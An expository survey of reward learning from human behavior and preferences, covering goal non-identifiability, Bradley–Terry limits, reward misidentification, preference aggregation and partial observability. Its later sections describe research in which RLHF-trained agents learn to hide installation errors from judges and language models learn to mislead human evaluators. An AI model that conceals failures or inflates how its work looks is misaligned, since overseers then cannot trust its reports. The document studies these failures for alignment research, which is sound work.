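Every possible reward fits the teacher's behavior, since a planner that ignores the reward can produce any policy. Without further assumptions, a robot has no safe policy, because whichever one it follows, some reward would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Changing the environment doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because someone who always takes the best action for a goal behaves, in every environment, just like someone who always takes the worst action for the opposite goal. Turning the power strip around can distinguish "left socket" from "nearest socket", but not either goal from its opposite.

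A learner can't distinguish a goal from its opposite by preferring simpler explanations. The same choices fit a teacher who picks the option with the highest score and a teacher who picks the lowest after the signs of the scores are reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner (how the teacher chooses) and the reward (the scores). A program that picks the lowest score is about as short as one that picks the highest, and reversing the signs adds almost nothing. The second explanation is therefore about as simple as the first, even if it seems absurd.

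A preference for simple explanations may even favor the empty one, in which the teacher follows a fixed routine and the reward is 0. The shortest program that specifies a planner and a reward fitting the behavior needs only a few more instructions to apply the planner to the reward and produce the policy. A few more turn that policy into a fixed routine and set the reward to 0. The empty explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest one that fits the behavior.

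An explanation people would accept is probably much longer, because it must specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to reproduce such details.

The results about the opposite goal and the empty explanation are proved for programming languages that can express these operations briefly. The claim that the sensible explanation is much longer is a conjecture, supported by examples of how differently people judge rationality. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture, because confusing a goal with its opposite is a serious enough error by itself.

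People still infer each other's goals every day, and often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. A learner needs such assumptions too, and can't get them from behavior alone.

### Assumptions about human error

The simplest assumption, called noisy rationality, is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. This rules out a teacher who always does the opposite of what she wants, but it fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a teacher uses the left socket six times out of ten from habit, even though the right one suits her better. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will infer that she prefers the left, however many recordings it gets.

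*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on errors in the assumed model of human behavior. Even with unlimited data, the usual noisy-rationality model is sure to find the optimal policies only if people take the best action most often. When actions are continuous, a tiny error in the assumed behavior can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward.

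One approach is to learn how behavior relates to goals from tasks where the goals are known. For example, developers could ask people to plug a charger into a specified socket, record what they do, and train a network to predict the goal from the recording. The recordings can include clumsy attempts, or gestures that don't perform the task. The argument that goals can't be inferred from behavior alone doesn't rule this out, because the network also learns from the known goals.

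The method came close to the best possible score on an earlier benchmark with flawed demonstrators. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor they were. Learning to pick up and place objects still required an exceptionally accurate reward.

The method works only if people behave the same way while it is being trained and when it is later used. That is plausible for sockets, where an experimenter can assign the goal. It is much less certain for goals that people find hard to state, because nobody can then label the training examples correctly. People may also pursue an assigned goal differently from one of their own.

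Economists often assume a value for the reward of one action in each situation. In the plug example, if we assume that leaving the plug on the table and holding it both earn 0, we have the two missing numbers and can rule out reward C. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers assumed that readers of serialized fiction earn 0 when they quit. If such an assumption is wrong, the inferred reward can still fit the recorded behavior perfectly but predict the wrong behavior after a change.

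### More environments and more kinds of data

Watching the teacher handle the greasy plug would also rule out reward C, because she would keep plugging it in instead of putting it down. Rawat and Rust report a proof that behavior in two environments can determine the reward up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. The result still depends on a correct model of how the teacher makes mistakes.

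A comparison can provide the missing information without a new environment. Suppose a judge compares a clip of the robot holding the plug with a clip of it plugging the charger in. The second clip is better under reward A, by 1 point to 0, but the first is better under reward C, by −1 to −9. A reliable answer distinguishes the two rewards, as long as the judge scores only what happens in each clip and not what is likely to follow.

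Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces ambiguity about the teacher's goal whenever each rules out goals that the other can't. They also find that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguity in a fixed environment, so changing the environment may help more than adding another kind of feedback.

### Choosing without knowing the reward

When more data aren't available, developers can look for a choice that works reasonably well under every reward that still fits. Most existing methods instead pick one of those rewards and treat it as correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option $x$ with the smallest worst-case loss,

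$$\min_x \; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; L(r,x),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit the data and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the teacher wants the left socket or the nearest one. Using the wrong socket loses 10 points, and stopping to ask loses 1. The robust choice is to ask, because it limits the worst possible loss to 1 point.

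Lazzati and Metelli illustrate their algorithm, Rob-ReL, with a simulated three-lane road that has a ball, a square and a triangle on it. A fictional driver, Alice, values these items at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm doesn't receive those values. It has to use one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of individual drives to estimate how much more Alice would gain by always steering right than by always steering left.

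The true difference was 0.39 in favor of steering right. Across the rewards that fit the six pieces of feedback, the difference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL chose the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

The range includes zero, so the feedback didn't even show which policy Alice preferred. Reporting the worst-case error reveals this uncertainty, which a single inferred reward would have hidden. But the demonstration was small and used exact descriptions of the policies and the road. Rob-ReL also only estimates the difference in value between two given policies, and doesn't search for the best policy overall.

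To choose robustly, Rob-ReL also needs an assumed limit on how far the demonstrator can fall short of the best possible behavior in each demonstration. Without that limit, every reward would fit the demonstration, including the opposite of the true one, and every choice would have a large worst-case loss.

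## What does a choice between two options fail to say?

Suppose a judge gets two answers to a tax question and picks the first. The recorded choice doesn't show whether that answer was slightly clearer or whether the other one would have led to a fine. It also doesn't show the judge's reason, or whether the judge read both answers to the end.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the only evidence of a preference's strength is how often judges disagree. If 73% of judges agree, the score gap is 1 point, and if 88% agree, it is 2. If all the judges agree, the gap could be 10 points or 1,000. This inference works only when judges disagree because the answers are close in value. Judges may also disagree because some missed a mistake or because they want different things.

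### When judges miss the difference

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the Bradley–Terry model. The logarithm of the odds that a judge picks A over B becomes

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better A would be than B by the judge's own standards if the judge checked everything that matters. $\beta$ is how much attention the judge gives this difference, and $\eta$ is a bias unrelated to it, such as a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. In the standard model, $\eta$ is 0 and $\beta$ is the same for every pair.

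Suppose one tax answer is barely better than another ($\Delta = 0.2$) and judges read both carefully ($\beta = 1$). In a second pair, one answer contains a serious mistake ($\Delta = 4$) that few judges check for ($\beta = 0.05$). The log odds are 0.2 in both cases, so judges pick the better answer 55% of the time, and fitting the standard model gives the same small gap for both pairs.

More votes would make the 55% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which case applies. Xing proves that if $\eta$ can differ between pairs, any set of values fits any set of choices. Even if $\eta$ is always 0, the choices rule out only values that contradict the majority in some pair.

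When attention is low, it also takes more votes to learn which answer is better, let alone by how much. Suppose one answer is 1 point better than the other, and a developer wants at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. Xing's lower bound on the number of votes needed is 4 when $\beta$ is 1 and 325 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

Xing also analyzed an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The time people took to choose carried more information about the size. Some people's choices were six times as sensitive to the difference as others'. Judging angles is very different from judging tax advice, but the experimenter knew the true differences, which nobody knows for most written answers.

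### When no set of scores fits

If judges' attention varies between pairs, the fitted scores can put the wrong answer first even when the majority is right about every pair. In a version of Xing's example, A is worth 2 points, B 1 and C 0. Judges pick A over B 55% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. They pick A over C only 55% of the time because A's advantage is hard to see.

The fitted scores are about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of A beating C must equal the log odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C, so the first two rates imply that A should beat C 77% of the time. No three scores can reproduce all three rates, so the fitted scores are a compromise, and B's clear win over C raises B's score above A's.

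*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the general condition in terms of odds. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1. When the data break this rule, training finds the scores whose predictions are closest on average, and pairs that judges compare more often count for more. In the example above, B comes first if judges see the three pairs equally often, but A comes first if 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs. Collecting more votes in the same proportions wouldn't change either ranking.

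Even when the Bradley–Terry model fits a set of comparisons perfectly, its scores may not measure anyone's strength of preference. Suppose developers build comparisons without judges, by drawing each "winning" answer from a strong language model and each "losing" answer from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits such data perfectly, and that an answer's score is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write it. If the strong model gives an answer 8% of the time and the weak one gives it 2% of the time, the answer scores log 4, or about 1.4.

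To check for misfit in real votes, Xing used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. No set of scores could explain about 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Random voting noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

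This is good evidence that one score per model can't fully explain the votes, but the misfit is small, at about 0.003 bits per vote, and less clear when ties count as half a win. Pooling votes from many people with different questions and tastes can produce the same misfit, so the pattern may have nothing to do with attention.

### When a reward model learns the wrong reason

A reward model is trained on judges' choices without their reasons, so it may learn to reward anything that usually accompanies the winning option. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with three simulated robot tasks. Software compared attempts using a known reward function, so the researchers could check what the reward model learned. They trained each reward model on about 52,000 comparisons, then trained a policy to score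 well under that model.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded attempt approached the person's face from the front, so how far back the spoon moved predicted which attempt won a comparison about as well as how close it came to the mouth. The policy moved the spoon to the head and even behind it. It received more than twice as much learned reward as a policy that actually fed the person.

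The reward models had plenty of comparisons, but almost none that showed a spoon behind someone's head. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting feedback on the new situations that a policy reaches, much as DAgger does for demonstrations. They also found that removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, greatly improved the policy. Accuracy on new comparisons sometimes rose while the policy got worse, so it was a poor guide to how well the policy would perform.

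Language reward models have similar problems. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used software to rewrite answers with more padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vague claims while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People compared 100 pairs of answers for each feature. Reward models and language models acting as judges chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time, and their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons. On average across the five features, having more of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

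Slight imbalances in the reward models' training data may explain this. In that data, when only one of two answers had the feature, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time and the one with a list 65.5% of the time. But people also liked lists in the controlled test, and the reward models disagreed with them least about lists. The models' preference for lists may therefore be partly what people want and partly a shortcut.

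Developers can add training pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses. This modestly reduced disagreement with the human majority, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Stronger corrections can remove qualities that judges value. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites tests in which two corrections for length reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. It also argues that correcting one shortcut can push training toward another, because reward models rely on several at once.

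Another approach separates the features that should affect the score from those that shouldn't. To test one such method, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds the same flattering phrase to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If the additions are independent, the chosen answer is the one with the phrase in 94% of the pairs where only one answer has it. The paper reports that its reward model is much less sensitive to flattery and length than the alternatives.

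Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that a learner can recover the relevant features from data under certain assumptions about how the text is generated. Those assumptions have to supply information that the choices don't. If the longer answer is also more thorough in every comparison, a learner can't tell from the choices alone whether the judge prefers length or thoroughness.

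### When judges want different things

Even attentive judges with good reasons can disagree. Suppose 60 people prefer A by 1 unit and 40 prefer B by 10. On average, B is better by

$$0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3.4 \text{ units}.$$

If everyone always votes for the option they prefer, A wins with 60% of the vote. But if people choose with the random errors that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, A's expected share is

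$$0.6 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} + 0.4 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{10}} \approx 0.44,$$

so B wins. The 60 people have a weak preference and often vote for B by mistake, while the other 40 almost never vote for A.

The result therefore depends on how many mistakes people make. If more time to think made everyone choose as consistently as they would with preferences twice as strong, A would get 53% and win again, even though its average utility is lower.

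Even when the noise puts B first, a reward model gives B a lead of only 0.25 points, the same lead it would learn if all 100 people preferred B by 0.25 units. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ambiguity arises unless the chance of choosing an option rises in a straight line with the strength of preference. The Bradley–Terry curve flattens for strong preferences, so someone with a preference of 10 units affects the vote hardly more than someone with 5.

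*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem with a chatbot that gives advice about paying for college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. If the chatbot learns from their choices, it will mention the grant less often. This saves most users a minor annoyance but can seriously harm the few who need the money.

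The researchers call a user's income *hidden context*, which means anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. The judge's identity, mood or instructions can also be hidden context. The researchers prove that no method can always rank options by average utility from choices that lack this context, even with unlimited data.

Averaging utility treats one person's unit of utility as equal to another's, which votes can't establish. It can also cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. But developers who want a different balance between people's preferences can't calculate it from the votes either.

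### The voting rule inside a reward model

Fitting one score per option to pooled choices amounts to holding an election under a particular rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the fitted scores rank options by their *Borda count*. In this setting, an option's Borda count is its average chance of beating another option drawn at random:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\,[P(y \succ z)].$$

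Halpern and colleagues prove that, at the best fit, the average win rate the scores predict for each option must equal its actual average win rate. Otherwise, a small change to that option's score would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the option with the higher score also has the higher Borda count.

With only two options, this is the same as majority rule, but a third option can change the result. Suppose C is a slightly worse copy of B, and everyone votes without errors. The 60 people then rank the options A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

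| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The 60 could restore A's lead by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would reduce B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count generally gives people a reason to misreport their preferences in this way.

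Copies matter because language models often write many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that have many others similar to them. This makes the scores less sensitive to copies, but developers have to decide which answers count as similar.

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues show that this replaces Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many others they beat. In the example, A beats both other options and comes first. Keeping only the majority's choice, which looks like a way to clean up noisy data, can therefore decide which group gets the option it prefers.

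The Borda result assumes that the reward model can score each option independently, but a real reward model calculates scores from shared features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model that scores answers by adding up weighted features can rank one answer above another even when every judge preferred the second. This happens when the weights that best fit the other comparisons reverse the order of that pair.

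### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate the largest possible loss in average utility in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that a person whose utilities for two answers differ by $d$ picks the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-kd})$, where $k$ measures how consistently people choose. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method always gets at least half of the best possible average.

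If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

even with unlimited people. Suppose $k$ is 5, and 20% of people give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The other 80% give A a utility of 0 and every other answer 0.1. A wins about half of its comparisons, and a slight change in the size of the two groups would make it exactly half. All the other answers tie with each other.

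Answer A has an average utility of 0.20 and every other answer has 0.08, so A is 2.5 times as good. But in every comparison, people choose the two answers equally often, so the data don't show which answer is best. If there are many answers, a method that learns from these comparisons will almost certainly pick one of the others.

The worst case for standard RLHF depends on how the developers limit training. Without a penalty for moving away from the original language model, its distortion is at most $D^2$. *Nash learning from human feedback* does better, with a distortion of exactly $D$, the best that any method can guarantee. Without using scores, it looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival policy.

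| Consistency, $k$ | Chance of picking an answer that is better by 0.2 | Nash learning | RLHF without a penalty, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.0 | 25.0 |

More consistent choices lead to a larger possible loss, because judges' mistakes are the only sign of how much they care.

In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original, usually to preserve its fluency and other abilities. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $k$. The example below, with $k = 5$, follows their construction.

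| Answer | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for 3% of people | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

Suppose C appears in the comparison data 150 times as often as A or B. The scores for A and B then depend mostly on how they do against C, so B gets the higher score. The trained model has to stay close to the original language model, so if the original almost never writes C, the trained model can only choose between A and B. RLHF makes it choose B, which has less than a sixth of A's average utility.

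Nash learning chooses A because A beats B in 71% of direct comparisons. Its guaranteed limit stays at $D$ no matter how strongly the developers tie the model to the original. RLHF may have no such limit if some pairs of answers appear together much more often than others.

The researchers constructed these worst cases, so they don't measure how much utility RLHF loses with real users. But they show that the comparisons should include the kinds of answers the model will write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF does when the compared answers exactly match the model's.

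Nash learning can also handle majorities that go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This can happen even if each person's ranking is consistent. Nash learning then gives each of the three answers some of the time instead of forcing them into an order. But it can't measure how strongly people feel. If the 60 people from the earlier example vote without errors, Nash learning chooses A, just as majority rule does.

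### Predicting a range of scores

The method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, *distributional preference learning*, predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, every answer has an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the chance of preferring A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread marks an answer whose value seems to depend on something missing from the data.

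The researchers tested the idea on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Judges had chosen the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's input didn't include which standard they had used. The test prompts were *jailbreaks*, written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The last two rows are for a version of the method that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores.

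| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with judges about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its predicted range, which penalizes answers that are very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other. Predicting a range didn't help by itself, and the version that used the average score did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model. The method also detected that information was missing from the combined data. In the normal-distribution version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness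 data, but 53% when the two were combined.

A wide range doesn't show why people disagreed. It could come from different instructions, different values or careless reading. Using the low end of the range also penalizes any answer that some people dislike, so it would probably make the college chatbot even less likely to mention the Pell Grant.

### Keeping track of who chose what

A separate range for each option also loses the connection between one person's judgments. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, explain why this matters when a robot takes several steps. Suppose there are two steps, and at each one half the users like the first option and the other half like the second. One plan pleases the same half at both steps, and another pleases each half once. The ranges are identical because half the users are happy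 at every step of both plans, even though the first plan never gives the other half an option they like.

Their method learns a set of complete reward functions or policies instead of a single compromise. It starts with random candidates and puts the recorded comparisons in random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first comparison, then those that also agree with the second, and continues until one candidate is left or the comparisons run out. If no remaining candidate agrees with a comparison, the method skips it. Repeating this with different orders selects candidates that suit different groups, and small random changes to those candidates produce new ones for the next round.

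The method doesn't require information about who made each choice or how many groups there are. However, its theory assumes that people choose without errors. A candidate only has to match which option was chosen, so the method doesn't recover how strongly a group prefers one option to the other. A robot also needs at least a few choices from a new user to find out which member of the set suits that person.

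Developers could instead record which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out which kinds of people a population contains and how common each is. With one comparison per person, an even split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal groups strongly disagree. The proofs assume that people's preferences follow a fairly simple formula, so they don't show that two comparisons would be enough for real judgments of language models.

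Suppose each of the 100 people from the earlier example compares A and B twice, with independent errors. About 76% of them would give the same answer both times. If everyone instead preferred B by 0.25 units, only 51% would. The total votes for A and B would be the same in both populations, but developers could tell them apart if they knew which answers came from the same person. In practice, people may remember and repeat their first answer, so developers would probably need to ask different but related questions.

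Very strong preferences would still be hard to measure. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers B by 10 units chooses A only about once in 22,000 choices. Someone who prefers B by 20 units chooses A even less often, and no realistic number of questions would reveal the difference.

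## What happens when the judge sees only part of what the learner did?

A judge who skims a tax answer can miss a mistake that is on the page. When a software agent installs programs or searches the web, much of the work happens out of the judge's sight, so the judge may have no way to see the mistake. The judge has to rate the agent based on a guess about what it did.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this into a model. An attempt has a full history $s$, but the judge sees only a record of it, $o(s)$, such as a log file. The judge considers the histories that could have produced the record, gives each one a probability $B(s' \mid o)$, and rates the record by the average:

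$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s').$$

Here $G$ is the true value of a history by the judge's own standards. When comparing two records, the judge picks the higher-rated one more often, following the Bradley–Terry formula. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the judge saw everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is how good each attempt looks to the judge, instead of $G$.

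### An agent that can hide an error

In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. The agent can try it normally, try it with error messages turned off, or stop after the driver. A successful installation appears in the log whether or not error messages are on. The driver alone is worth 1 point, and both programs together are worth 11. A visible CUDA failure brings the total to −4, and a hidden one brings it to −5 because the judge dislikes concealment.

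If the log ends after the driver, the judge can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. A judge who thinks these equally likely rates the log at

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2.$$

That is a poor rating, but still better than the −4 for a visible failure.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True average value | Average value as judged |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA normally | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
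| Tries CUDA with error messages off | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to turn off the error messages, although judges would prefer the normal attempt if they could see the whole history. When Lang and colleagues simulated this case, the trained agent hid its errors.

The normal attempt gets the best rating only if the judge is more than 83% sure that a log like this conceals a failure. But suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. Stopping after the driver is then the best choice, worth 1 point, while a normal attempt averages −2.5 and an attempt with error messages off averages −3.4. RLHF can't learn to stop here, whatever the judge believes. An attempt with error messages off leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a better one if it succeeds, so its average rating is always higher.

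If the judge is 90% suspicious, the ratings are −4.4 for stopping, −2.9 for an attempt with error messages off, and −2.5 for a normal attempt. The agent learns to make a normal attempt even though it will probably fail, because a visible failure shows the judge that the agent isn't hiding one.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define these two problems by comparing the judge's rating of an attempt with its true value. The *overestimation error* is how far the rating is above the true value, and the *underestimation error* is how far it is below. Whichever doesn't apply is 0. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the averages of these errors over everything a policy does.

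A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its $E^+$ and its judged value are both higher than those of the truly best policy. In the first example, hiding errors raises $E^+$ from 0 to 1.5 and the judged value from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition doesn't require intention to deceive.

A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $E^-$ and a lower true value, meaning that it gives the judge a fairer impression but achieves too much less in return. The attempt that will probably fail lowers $E^-$ from 5.4 to 0 and the true value from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student spending a whole weekly meeting on a detailed report of last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

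They prove that RLHF produces at least one of these problems whenever the policy with the best ratings isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't get the best ratings. (The proof assumes that the same history always produces the same record.) It follows from

$$\text{judged value} = \text{true value} + E^+ - E^-.$$

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher judged value than the best policy but a lower true value. This is possible only if the judge overestimates the selected policy more than the best one, underestimates it less, or both. The same holds for methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

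The gap would disappear if the judge knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. Someone who knew that this agent always tries CUDA and hides its failures would rate the short log at −5. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Outside it, their model keeps the judge's beliefs fixed while the agent changes.

### Correcting for what the judge saw

If the developers know what the judge saw and what the judge believed about it, they can look for a reward function that explains the judge's choices given those beliefs. Sometimes this determines the true value of every history, up to a constant.

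In another example from the paper, an agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a mathematics package. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so a log that ends after Python could mean a quiet success or no attempt. Suppose the judge thinks a quiet success has a 10% chance and rates this log at 1.5 points, where doing nothing is worth 0. Then

$$0.1 \times \text{quiet success} + 0.9 \times \text{stopping after Python} = 1.5.$$

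This equation has two unknowns, but we can work out one of them from other logs. Suppose the ratings show that a failed NumPy installation is worth −1 without Python and 0 after installing Python. Rewards add up over the steps, so installing Python must be worth 1. Stopping after installing Python is therefore worth 1, and a quiet success is worth (1.5 − 0.9)/0.1 = 6.

When the researchers simulated a suspicious judge like this one, ordinary RLHF taught the agent to print a long success message that the judge would rather not read. The corrected method taught it to install NumPy quietly, which was the best policy. Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback leaves no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. For example, if the developers thought the judge gave a quiet success a 12% chance instead of 10%, they would calculate a value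 of about 5.2 instead of 6.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether error messages were on or off, so the ratings reflect only the average value of the two outcomes. If the judge thinks them equally likely, both could be worth 11 points, or a success with error messages on could be worth 1 and a success with them off 21. Every log would get the same rating under either set of values, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them. But under the second set, an attempt would average −1.5 points with error messages on and 8 with them off, so a learner that settled on those values would hide its errors.

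In general, any change $G'$ to the true values stays invisible if it averages to zero under the judge's beliefs for every record,

$$\sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\,G'(s') = 0 \quad \text{for all } o,$$

and some reward function could produce it. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, but this kind of ambiguity can.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, but in the fourth, the CUDA case with even odds, it learned a policy that hid errors. They attributed one of the three successes to luck because the feedback in that case was also ambiguous. The judge was a program with known beliefs, so these tests don't show whether developers could infer a real person's beliefs.

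### Describing a judge's beliefs more simply

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a judge's beliefs by features, such as whether a robot is holding a ball, because nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer. In a 2017 experiment, people watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes praised it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that the judge believed the ball was in the hand, they can treat the praise as approval of grasping rather than of what the hand actually did.

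The paper proves that the ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting the judge's beliefs about different records can reproduce every combination of features that actually occurs. Suppose a judge watching the charger lesson always assumes that a plug in the socket is also delivering power. The ratings then show only the combined value of the two features, so a robot can't learn how bad it is to leave a plug in a dead socket. Asking about more videos helps only if the judge believes that one feature is present without the other in some of them.

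Developers also have to know which features the judge uses, and these differ from person to person. Without further assumptions, developers can't infer both the judge's beliefs and the judge's goals from the ratings, for much the same reason that Armstrong and Mindermann gave for behavior. Lang and Forré show that a substitute set of features can work if a linear formula translates it into the judge's own features in a way that fits the judge's beliefs. They suggest building the substitute set from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but they haven't tested this.

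### Does training raise approval more than correctness?

The main human study on this question, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used small models that are now several generations old. One model learned to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Thirty-five people had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

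The reading task had two versions, one using a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other using a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments.

| Task | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
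| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. In the second row, people judging the trained model did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for both models, so they weren't making less effort. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them. But training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, and some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

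Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward model in the reading task never received the passage. The language model received only the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The language model could still learn to sound convincing, even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly from so little text.

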